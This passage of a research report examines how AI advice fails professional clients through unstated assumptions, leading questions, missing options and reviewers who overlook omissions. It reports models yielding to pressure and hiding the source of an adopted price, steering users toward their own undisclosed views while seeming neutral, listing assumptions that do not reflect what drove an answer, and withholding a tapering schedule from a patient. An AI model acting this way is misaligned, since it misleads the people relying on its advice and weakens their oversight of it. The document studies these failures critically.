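The most useful experiment on gain and loss wording would give late-2026 reasoning models real professional decisions in two versions. One would include the client's weights and enough figures to calculate an answer, and the other would leave the model to judge. Researchers would repeat every prompt, add plain paraphrases and measure how much value each changed recommendation lost. Switching from the nurse to the software lowers the clinic's score by 0.07, but switching between options that score 0.62 and 0.61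 makes almost no difference. None of the studies so far has measured this, so a change rate of 32.4% could mean frequent serious errors or mostly harmless indecision between close options. Stability alone wouldn't show that the advice is good, because a model that answered "no" to everything would never change its advice.

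## Whether assumptions are brought into the open

A model's recommendation that a clinic hire a nurse may rest on premises that nobody has checked. It may rely on the clinic manager's claim that a staff shortage causes the long waits, or on the model's own assumption that nurses are available locally, which the manager never mentioned. The model may also be biased toward hiring people over buying software, and recommend a nurse whatever the manager says. Any of these can make the advice wrong for the clinic, even if the model gives the same advice for every equivalent wording of the request.

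Analysts can use records of past waits to correct a mistaken assumption about staffing, and can call a recruiter to find out whether nurses are available, as long as someone notices that the recommendation depends on these things. A model's tendency to favor certain options is harder to deal with because nothing in the request indicates it.

### Premises the client supplies

In one task from *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of realistic work requests in health care and finance, an urgent-care clinician asks for a read of the lab results before discharging a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a facial paralysis, on the steroid prednisone. The request contains an unstated problem, and a model that treats the diagnosis and treatment as settled may miss a reason not to send the patient home.

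*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily a suggestion in the request leads a model to a wrong answer. Its multiple-choice questions cover 500 cases in which a model has to categorize a legal or financial problem or diagnose a patient. In one case, someone wants to sue a national chain over a store that has since closed, and asks whom to name in the claim. The right category is "courts", and a tempting wrong one is "consumer".

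The researchers inserted the suggestion at three levels. At the root level, they asked a leading question, such as "Is this a consumer question?" At the propositional level, they kept the question neutral but added a premise favoring one answer, such as the user's dissatisfaction with the store. At the global level, they used both. The table shows accuracy for five of the nine open models when the suggestion favored a wrong answer.

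| Model | Leading question | Premise with a neutral question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 85.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 29.3% | 78.4% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 47.7% | 77.1% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 34.3% | 76.6% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 61.0% | 67.4% | 58.9% |

All nine models scored lower with a leading question than with a neutral question that had a misleading premise attached. Oddly, they scored higher with the misleading premise than with no premise (55% to 62%). One likely reason is that the premises were true details from the case, such as the user's unhappiness with the store. They were chosen to mislead, but drawing attention to any detail may have helped. The experiment therefore shows that leading questions are dangerous, but it doesn't show that models resist false premises.

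The results pool law, medicine and finance, so they don't show which field is most at risk. The models were also small by the standards of late 2026 and had to answer in a few words without reasoning first. Within each model family, the larger models generally resisted leading questions better.

### A price from an intern

Professionals often supply a premise as a number. Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, collected more than 350,000 recommendations for the launch price of a premium T-shirt from two small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and GPT-5.4 Mini (2026). The brief gave a unit cost of $12 and placed the shirt in a market segment priced from $40 to $95. With no suggested price, the median recommendation was $65 from Claude and $58 from GPT.

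The researchers then added a sentence saying that someone had suggested a particular price. When the suggestion was $52, Claude lowered its average recommendation by about $8 if it came from the consulting firm McKinsey and by less than $3 if it came from an intern. That is reasonable, since a consultant's figure may contain information. GPT, by contrast, raised its average by about $11 when the suggestion was $70, regardless of who had made it.

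The suggestion affected Claude much more when it came after Claude had answered. The researchers asked "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and named the suggested price and its source. If the model kept its original price, they repeated the suggestion more assertively, up to four times. The table shows how often each model adopted exactly the suggested price.

| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude, first challenge | Claude, by the fifth | GPT, first challenge | GPT, by the fifth |
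|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | 0% | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| $52 / $47 | 99.6% | 100% | 25.9% | 68.9% |
| $78 / $70 | 97.5% | 100% | 32.1% | 68.1% |
| $100 / $90 | 63.6% | 99.3% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| $160 / $160 | 12.6% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In one conversation, Claude recommended $48 as a competitive launch price for a shirt, then switched to $160 after hearing that an intern had suggested that figure. Claude now said the materials and European production put the shirt in the luxury tier, which contradicted the segment in the brief. It did not mention the intern, so a manager who saw only the final answer could not tell where the price came from.

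No single price was correct, so moderate changes are not necessarily mistakes. The follow-up message cast doubt on the first answer while suggesting another, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of pressure. But the switch to $160 is hard to defend on any reading of the brief. The two models differed, so giving in this readily is not inevitable.

### Gaps the model fills

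Researchers who study product advice distinguish the facts a client states from the beliefs a model adds. This distinction matters whenever a request is incomplete, when a model can ask for the missing fact, state its assumption, or choose a default without saying so.

A model that silently adopts a default can give a correct number for the wrong question. For example, a model asked for the returns of an Indian mutual fund could truthfully answer 14.72% or 13.97% a year, because the fund comes in two versions with different fees. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) calls it "frame collapse" when a model settles on one reading without establishing it or saying so. Checking the answer against its source doesn't reveal the problem, because the figure is real.

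Older models almost never asked for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 trivia questions, more than half of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Most also labeled many clear questions ambiguous, so part of this apparent recognition is a tendency to call questions ambiguous. When the models were simply told to answer, even those that asked most often requested clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. They asked even less when given background passages.

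Research agents, which search for documents and write long reports, are closer to professional use. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what three junior researchers had left out of their first requests to such an agent. The omissions were mainly the scope of the question, precise technical terms, and preferences about the answer. The team then removed the same sorts of detail from questions in existing benchmarks. The table shows what three agents did on two of those benchmarks when all such details were removed.

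| Agent | Benchmark | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools (2026) | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools (2026) | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| DR Tulu-8B (2025) | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu-8B (2025) | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| Tongyi-DR (2025) | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
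| Tongyi-DR (2025) | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

One question concerned a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the operation was left out of the question, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the agents and benchmarks, removing all the details cut scores by 26% to 65%. Nobody could have guessed some of those details, so the lower scores are not entirely the agents' fault, but failing to mention that something was missing is a clearer fault. The share of citations that supported the text did not change significantly, so well-supported text does not show that a report answers the client's question.

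In three of four comparisons, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that didn't. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may mainly notice serious gaps, which would make those cases harder from the start. The scoring also gave no credit for warning readers, who could then correct the assumption and ask again.

### What newer models do

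The best models of autumn 2026 handle some gaps in a request much better. Yadav and colleagues gave eleven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, tables of fund returns with each version of the fund labeled. The request left out one detail, either which version the investor held or whether the money went in as a lump sum or monthly payments. Of the 713 answers that gave a figure and on which both automatic scorers agreed, 149 neither named the missing detail nor asked about it, and five models produced 140 of those. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol named the missing detail every time.

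Models did worse when the data contained only one figure with a vague label. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B gave wrong answers in 96 of 126 cases, compared with 7 of 126 when they saw every figure clearly labeled. In one case, GPT-4.1 reported a field called "growth" as the money flowing into a group of funds, which overstated the true amount 2.9 times. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 38 of 126 cases, and mostly asked or pointed out the problem.

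An investment client may not know to mention their tax status. When Yadav and colleagues removed it from the records, Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed in all 20 runs that the investor lived in India, without stating the assumption. When the records contained the deciding facts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked them up without prompting and answered correctly in all 20 runs. These experiments show how such failures arise but not how common they are, partly because the researchers chose some models that had already failed.

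A model may ask for some of the facts it needs but not all of them. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models such as GPT-5 (2025) and Gemini 3 Flash (2025) on problems in which a known number of missing facts determines the answer, including diagnostic decisions from clinical guidelines. In logic problems that lacked two facts, models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. The models often stopped asking too early. In the clinical tasks, asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when they eventually got every fact.

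If a recommendation depends on four unrelated default assumptions, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

### When a question is worth asking

Making a model ask more often can lead it to ask unnecessary questions and give fewer correct answers. Yadav and colleagues told a small model, gpt-oss-20b, to compare what the user wanted with what the data measured before answering. On requests with vaguely labeled data, wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 of 53, but questions back to the user rose from 1 to 33, and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. When the data was clearly labeled and the model had no need to ask, it still asked in 21 of 53 cases.

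Whether to ask depends on the stakes. Let *e* be the chance that a default is wrong, *L* the loss if nobody corrects it, *r* the chance that the reader corrects it once the draft states it, and *c* the cost of asking. The expected costs are

silent default: eL

stated assumption: e(1 − r)L

question: c

Suppose there is a one in five chance that the clinic can't find a nurse, and discovering this late would cost $20,000. If the model silently assumes the clinic can find one, the average cost is $4,000. If the model states the assumption and the manager would correct it half the time when it's wrong, the average cost falls to $2,000. Asking the manager is far cheaper, since it takes only $50 of their time. But if the mistake would cost only $200, staying silent costs $40 on average, stating the assumption costs $20, and asking still costs $50, so the model should state the assumption and carry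 on.

### Preferences in the model

A model's advice can also reflect a preference that came from neither the client nor the facts. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "pro-AI bias" to mean a tendency to rank AI above other plausible options. At the clinic, a model with this bias could recommend AI scheduling software when reminder calls would work better and cost less.

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, looked for such preferences in six models, using 220 questions with no agreed answer. The topics were public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI. They asked each question in four ways. They first made the model choose a side, and treated that choice as the model's own view. In separate conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side, to help a user think through a question someone had posed,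 and to advise a user who had to make the decision. In the last two, the user mentioned leaning toward one side.

Two AI judges scored how strongly each reply supported either side. After adjusting the signs, +4 meant full support for the model's own side and −4 full support for the other. Let *s₁* be the score when the user leaned toward the model's side, and *s₂* the score when the user leaned against it. The researchers then calculated

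own influence = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

user influence = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

A model that always supported the user would score +4 and −4, which gives an own influence of 0 and a user influence of 4. In one pair of replies, Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) favored keeping a small team's code in a single repository whichever way the user leaned. Its reply scored +2.0 when the user agreed and +2.5 when the user preferred several repositories, which gives an own influence of 2.25 and a user influence of −0.25.

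All six models could argue for either side almost equally well on request, but they differed sharply when helping a user think through a question. The first three columns of figures below cover public policy. The last covers all topics and counts only replies that criticized the user's position one-sidedly.

| Model (2026 unless noted) | Own influence | User influence | Replies with no verdict | Critical replies that stated a view as the model's own |
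|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 1% |
| Ministral 14B (2025) | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 0% |

On policy, only Grok steered strongly toward its own side, while three models mostly followed the user. Every model pushed its own view more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on policy. Across all topics, replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user disagreed with the model's side and 16% when the user agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not say that it held a view.

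That 85% overstates how much of the models' opinion was hidden. All of Grok's replies about canceling student debt began with "No", which left little doubt about its position, even if it never called this an opinion. Human consultants also criticize plans without stating a preference of their own. It is more troubling when a model promises to test the user's idea even-handedly and then favors the same side whoever is asking. A client who sees only one reply can't detect that pattern.

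### What a list of assumptions leaves out

The obvious remedy is to ask the model to list its assumptions. This should help most with gaps, since the models that Su and Cardie tested recognized many ambiguities when asked but seldom raised them otherwise. Another reason to ask is that the assumptions a model lists can be connected to what drives its answer. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) had models state what they assumed about a user, such as that the user was seeking validation. It found internal signals associated with those assumptions, and adjusting these signals changed how much the model flattered the user.

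But the connection is unreliable. In earlier experiments, models often left planted hints out of their explanations and named the wrong attribute as decisive. In the pricing experiment, Claude adopted the intern's price and gave reasons that would have suited an independent analysis. If the manager had then asked for its assumptions, Claude might have listed the luxury positioning but not its reliance on the intern's price.

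A model can also state a fact correctly when asked and still fail to use it. When Yadav and colleagues asked, GPT-4.1 correctly stated the 30% tax that India withholds from certain investors living abroad. Yet in all ten runs as a financial assistant, it gave such an investor the pre-tax payout. In another test, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the investor's status in all 15 runs, then repeated a figure for Indian residents in 14 of them. In either case, a list of assumptions that included the investor's tax status would have looked reassuring, even though the answer didn't take that status into account.

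Some influences on a model's choices may not be premises. Zheng reports in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* that training models on positive or negative text changed how much financial risk they took, even when the text was unrelated to finance. A model seems unlikely to list the tone of its training text among its assumptions.

Pradhan and colleagues found the most direct evidence of an influence that doesn't appear in the answer. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the three open models. On policy questions, it identified the side Ministral had chosen with 88% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies mostly followed the user. Pushing the activity against the model's own side reversed the advice of Ministral and Qwen but barely changed Muse's. A random push of the same strength did not reverse the advice. The full-strength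 push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, but a weaker one moved its advice in the same direction.

Clients can't inspect a commercial model in this way, but they can ask it to choose a side in a new conversation before mentioning their own preference. The researchers learned each model's view this way, so the models will often state one if asked directly. However, knowing a model's view may not stop it from influencing clients. Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which warning people that a system was sycophantic changed their opinion of it without reliably reducing its influence on them.

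A better way to check a list of assumptions is to change one and ask the model again. If the draft lists a nurse's availability as an assumption, the manager can say that no nurse is available and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, either the assumption was not decisive or the model is not using it.

Researchers could do this systematically with late-2026 models and real professional requests. They would plant a mistaken premise in some requests, remove a decisive fact from others, and have users lean in opposite directions on the same decision. They would then reverse each premise in turn to see which ones changed the recommendation. Suppose ten did, and a model listed eight assumptions, including six of those ten. The list would contain 60% of the premises that affected the recommendation, and a quarter of its entries would be irrelevant to it. The test should also include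 complete requests, so that a model can't score well by questioning everything.

Those who want people to make the final choice need the lists to catch a high share of assumptions, because a manager can't approve a premise that the draft doesn't mention. If the lists reliably caught missing facts but not the models' own preferences, managers could use them to check the facts, but would need another way to detect whether those preferences had influenced the draft.

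## How missing options and poor weighting lower recommendation quality

A poor recommendation costs the client the difference in value between the best course of action available and the one the client takes. Let V* be the value of the best alternative that exists, V_L the value of the best one on the option list, and V_C the value of the one chosen. The loss then splits in two:

V* − V_C = (V* − V_L) + (V_L − V_C)

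Coverage loss comes from alternatives missing from the list, and selection loss comes from choosing the wrong alternative on the list. A clinic that hires a nurse (0.62) because nobody thought of reminder calls (0.71) has a coverage loss of 0.09 and no selection loss. If it buys scheduling software (0.55) instead, it also has a selection loss of 0.07, for a total loss of 0.16.

### What a weighting error costs

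Poor weighting causes losses when it leads to the wrong selection. If a draft swaps the clinic's weights on waiting time and cost, software ranks above the nurse, and the clinic loses 0.07 by buying it. Correcting the weights alone would reduce the total loss from 0.16 to 0.09. Adding reminder calls to the list would eliminate the loss even with the weights swapped, because they score highest under both sets of weights, but most missing options are not strong enough to do that.

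Small weighting errors do limited damage. With workload held at 0.2 and a true weight of *w* on waiting time, the nurse beats software by

0.7*w* − 0.28

The two options score equally when *w* is 0.4. If *w* is 0.41 and the draft uses 0.39, the draft recommends the wrong option, but the clinic loses only 0.007 because the two are nearly equal. An error of size *e* in this weight causes a loss of at most 0.7*e*. A coverage loss has no such limit, since a missing option can be far better than anything on the list.

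### When a longer list helps

Adding an option to a list can't increase the coverage loss, but it gives the chooser another chance to make a mistake. Suppose 40 options exist and their true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The list is a random sample of these options, and the chooser's estimate of each score has a random error with the same standard deviation. The average losses are then as follows.

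| Options on the list | Coverage loss | Selection loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The selection loss nearly doubles as the list grows, but the total loss falls by about half. Even someone with imperfect judgment gains from a longer list, as long as the added options are as good on average as the earlier ones.

Adding options to a list can do harm when the new options are worse on average. Suppose the clinic manager knows that the nurse is worth 0.62, and a model offers a further suggestion. Such suggestions are worth 0.50 on average, again with a standard deviation of 0.1. The manager estimates the suggestion's value with the same error as before and adopts it if the estimate is above 0.62, which happens about one time in five. The adopted suggestions have an average estimated value of 0.70 but an average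 true value of 0.60, so the manager would have done better to ignore the model.

A second manager, whose errors are half as large, adopts fewer suggestions, and those are worth 0.64 on average. The same advice therefore helps this manager but harms the first. The first manager could avoid the loss by adopting only suggestions rated above 0.74, to allow for possible overrating.

### How many alternatives organizations consider

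Managers often consider only one option. In *Surprising but true*, Nutt (1999) examined 356 decisions by senior managers in medium to large American and Canadian organizations, on matters such as equipment, staffing and new products. Nutt interviewed the key participants and followed each decision for two years. About half of the decisions failed. Managers developed several options in fewer than 20% of cases, and when they did, the success rate was 70% instead of 56%.

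When a backlog of social security appeals grew at the Ohio Department of Claims, the director and staff treated it as a procedural problem and decided to process similar claims in groups. The backlog had reached a year before the director came across a loophole in the law that had made more people eligible to claim, which the legislature then closed. Closing the loophole would never have appeared on a list of better ways to process claims.

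The 14-point difference in success rates is weak evidence that considering more options leads to better choices. Nutt judged success mainly by whether the organization put a decision to use and kept using it, so a completed merger counted as a success even if it destroyed value. Nutt also notes that managers can use other options to show the merits of the one they prefer. Presenting several options might therefore help a manager win colleagues over without improving the choice.

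Managers who consider several options may also have more time, more money or less pressure from above, any of which could help a decision succeed. There were at most 71 such decisions, so the difference has a margin of error of at least 12 points. *Why Decisions Fail*, Nutt's book on more than 400 decisions, also puts the failure rate at half but warns that the true rate may be higher, because organizations tend to cover up failures that escape public attention.

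### Consultants who picked the wrong brand

Experiments can separate the effect of AI help from the effects of time and money. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in writing prompts. About half developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas and drafting a press release. The others studied a company's brands and recommended the one with the most potential for growth.

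The researchers designed the brand problem to mislead GPT-4. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders held details that changed the answer.

| Group | Quality of work on the shoe (out of 10) | Picked the right brand | Persuasiveness and coherence of the brand advice (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.38 | 84.5% | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 5.68 | 70.6% | 6.90 |
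| GPT-4 and training | 5.86 | 60.0% | 7.33 |

The consultants already had the list of brands, so the drop in accuracy came entirely from choosing the wrong one. Training in prompting did not help and may have made the choices worse, though the difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI-assisted advice more persuasive, even when it recommended the wrong brand.

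GPT-4's advantage on the shoe task depended partly on who did the grading. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues had students with footwear design experience rate the creativity of the ideas, the advantage was 12% to 14%, compared with 30% to 34% for overall quality in the main analysis. The graders rated written answers, so the grades don't show whether any of the shoes would have sold.

The researchers chose a problem that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, which might well use the interview notes correctly. There is also no figure for how much choosing the wrong brand would have cost.

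At the clinic, choosing software over the nurse lowers the result by 0.07, so a rise of 24.5 percentage points in wrong choices would lower it by about 0.017 on average. The model would make up for that if it led the clinic to choose reminder calls over the nurse in one decision out of five. A model that makes selection worse can therefore still improve the final result through better coverage of the options.

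### The same advice to stronger and weaker businesses

An experiment in Kenya comes closer to measuring how advice affects real results. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small businesses, including fast-food stalls, poultry farms and cybercafes. They randomly assigned each owner either a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. The assistant answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, and the average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions.

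The researchers surveyed the owners about revenue and profit over the following two months. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant lowered performance by nearly 10% for owners whose businesses had been performing below the median and may have raised it by more than 15% for those above the median.

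Stronger and weaker performers asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the weaker performers more often cut prices and spent more on advertising. Stronger performers picked suggestions that suited their own business. One cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

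This resembles the case of the two clinic managers who get the same suggestions but differ in how well they judge them. The researchers attribute the difference to judgment, but they did not measure judgment directly or assign it at random. The weaker businesses may have had less money to invest or fewer customers who would pay for something new, so price cuts may have been among the few changes open to them. The analysis of which advice the owners followed was also exploratory.

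If judgment explains the split, giving a struggling owner a longer list of equally mixed suggestions could make things worse. The researchers instead suggest giving the AI more information about the business so it can filter out unsuitable advice, and having people review high-stakes decisions. They did not test either remedy.

### Newer field studies

Weaker performers seem to benefit more when the task is narrower. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment with customer-service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Effects varied between agents in a way that suggests AI can narrow performance gaps, the opposite of what happened in Kenya. One plausible reason for the difference is that a service agent can often use a suggested reply with little change, while a business owner has to decide which of two dozen suggestions to follow.

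*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) also found gains in business results. In randomized experiments on a global shopping platform, AI increased short-run sales in several of the seven workflows tested. Managers had picked the seven partly because they expected AI to raise sales there, so the results may not carry over to other workflows. Neither study measured whether AI helped anyone choose between courses of action.

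*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026), an observational study of product launches after ChatGPT's release, is more relevant to the number of options. It found that generative AI brought more people into entrepreneurship, especially people working alone, without a proportional increase in high-quality ventures. Making ideas easier to try apparently increased the number of attempts faster than the number of good ones. Other changes in the same period could have contributed, and an increase in weak ventures doesn't mean that any particular founder chose badly.

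### Counting harmful omissions in medicine

Medicine has some of the most detailed evidence on omissions because specialists can say which actions a case requires. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from 100 cases that family doctors and other generalists had referred to specialists in writing. For each case, they listed possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians independently rated every action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as a harm of commission.

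A treatment plan usually combines several actions, so the loss adds up over every useful action left out and every harmful one included, and is not just the gap between the best plan and the chosen one. The scoring gives a mild harm a weight of 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24. Suppose a case calls for two actions whose omission would cause severe harm and four whose omission would cause mild harm. A plan that leaves out only one of the first two contains five of the six actions, but its weighted coverage is only 28 out of 52, or 54%.

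The 2026 version tested 20 recent models and four clinical tools that look up medical references before answering. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the weakest system was better than no advice. Asking the general models for complete recommendations improved their scores.

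The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when a reply implied it but didn't state it, which exaggerates the number of omissions. Many of the omitted actions were counseling and follow-up, which a physician might add without being told. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues had eight language models generate the possible actions before physicians reviewed them, so leaving out a good treatment would not have counted as an error if all eight had missed it.

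The researchers also ran a trial that measured selection separately. In April 2026, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and they scored lower than many AI systems working alone. Adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced higher scores than the physicians or GPT-5.4 achieved separately. That combined score is a calculation, and the raters ignored financial costs, so it doesn't show that ordering every suggested test would be good practice.

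### Options a model knows but withholds

A model may also leave out an option it could have described. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 medical scenarios in which the appropriate answer often conflicts with a model's training to be cautious. In one, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. In all five replies, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When the request came from a psychiatrist, the model gave a schedule every time.

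The two requests also differed in wording and some clinical details, so the claimed profession may not explain the whole difference. Refusing the patient may be defensible, since the benchmark's reference answer says ten days is too short for a safe full reduction. But more medical knowledge would not have led the model to include the schedule in its answer to the patient.

Gringras scores omissions from 0 to 4 and harmful statements from 0 to 3. Across the benchmark, Claude Opus scored 0.79 for omissions and 0.16 for harmful statements, while GPT-5.2 (December 2025) scored 1.13 and 0.09. A test of harmful statements alone would have put GPT-5.2 ahead. However, GPT-5.2's omission score is probably inflated, because empty replies, nearly all caused by a limit on output length, count as the worst kind of omission. Claude Opus also graded its own replies in this comparison.

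How much omission graders find depends heavily on their instructions. A second AI judge, using a simpler procedure, found no harmful omission in 86.6% of the replies where the first evaluation had found one. Physicians who used the second judge's rubric agreed with that judge about as well as they agreed with each other, which suggests that the rubric was at fault. Because the scenarios deliberately set caution against helpfulness, the scores don't measure how often models withhold advice in ordinary use.

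### Penalties for what an answer leaves out

A benchmark that penalizes omissions needs to weight them against unnecessary warnings. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* gives a model a 7-point penalty for completely missing a serious case and a 1-point penalty for escalating a harmless one. If a case has probability *p* of being serious, the average penalty is 7*p* for failing to escalate it and 1 − *p* for escalating it with the right danger named. Escalating is therefore better when *p* is above 1/8, or 12.5%. If the two penalties were equal, the threshold would be 50%.

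Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 73.5, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol could be due to chance. A model that escalated every patient and always named the right danger would score only 42.7, so Opus 5.5 did not get its score just by escalating everyone. A hospital with few specialists might deduct more than 1 point for a needless escalation, which could change the ranking.

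Outside medicine, *PRBench* (2025) provides expert-written scoring rubrics for finance and law. One finance category rewards answers for describing the financial and regulatory risks of the request or the proposed method, so an otherwise correct answer can lose credit for omitting them. This category tests for missing risks rather than missing alternatives. For example, a draft could describe every risk of hiring a nurse without mentioning reminder calls as an alternative.

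### From a missing option to a worse outcome

The value lost to missing options depends on how often lists miss the best option and how much better it is than the best one listed. If drafts miss the best option in 20% of decisions, and that option beats the best listed one by 0.09, the average coverage loss is 0.018. If the difference is only 0.01, the loss is 0.002. The product tests discussed earlier measured how often lists missed the community's choices, but not how much worse off the buyers would have been.

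The Kenyan experiment measured the effect of AI advice on revenue and profit. But nobody listed and scored all the changes each owner could have made, so the results can't be divided into coverage and selection losses. NOHARM has such a list for each case, but specialists predicted the harms rather than observing them in patients. According to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), most comparisons of AI with physicians use simulated cases and don't establish that the systems are safe or effective in real care.

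The claim that a missing option leads to a worse outcome is therefore still an inference. The inference is safe when the missing option is an urgent test, but weaker when it is one of several reasonable business strategies. The harm from poor weighting is even less certain. None of these experiments changed the weights behind a recommendation and tracked the results, so the clinic's loss of 0.07 shows how such an error can do damage, but not how large the damage usually is.

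## Whether reviewers notice what a draft leaves out

A missing option does the clinic no harm if the manager adds it before deciding. Having a person approve an AI system's draft is therefore a safeguard only if reviewers add what the draft left out.

A reviewer can catch a false statement more easily than an omission, because the statement is there to check. A manager who reads that a nurse could start within a month can call a recruiter to confirm it. But if the draft leaves out reminder calls, every sentence in it may be true, and nothing prompts the manager to consider them. Reading the draft may also make the manager less likely to think of other options, because the listed ones are already in mind.

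*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) states the first problem as a formal limit on a reviewer who can judge any option perfectly but has to name it first. This reviewer can remove every bad option from a list. But if a good option is missing and the reviewer never names it, every check gives the same result as it would for a complete list. The limit applies to people as well as machines. If the reviewer were told that four good options exist when the draft lists three, the reviewer would know that one is missing but not what it is.

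The chance that a reviewer restores an omitted option is the chance of thinking of it multiplied by the chance of then seeing its merit. A manager with a 20% chance of thinking of reminder calls and a 90% chance of then approving them will restore them 18% of the time, and perfect judgment would raise that only to 20%.

### A diagram with missing branches

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978 on how people react to an incomplete list. College students saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Two other groups saw a diagram with three of the six named branches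 removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably did not cover all the possibilities.

Cars still fail for a given reason when its branch is removed from the diagram, so that branch's share of failures should move to "all other problems". Students with the full diagram attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. Students who did not see the first three of these branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to other problems, but they attributed 14.0%.

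| Who saw the shortened diagram | Branches removed | "Other" with the full diagram | What "other" should have been | What they put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students made only 16% of the increase needed, and the second made 28%. Both groups gave most of the missing share to the branches still on the page. In the first group, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged starting failures less likely overall.

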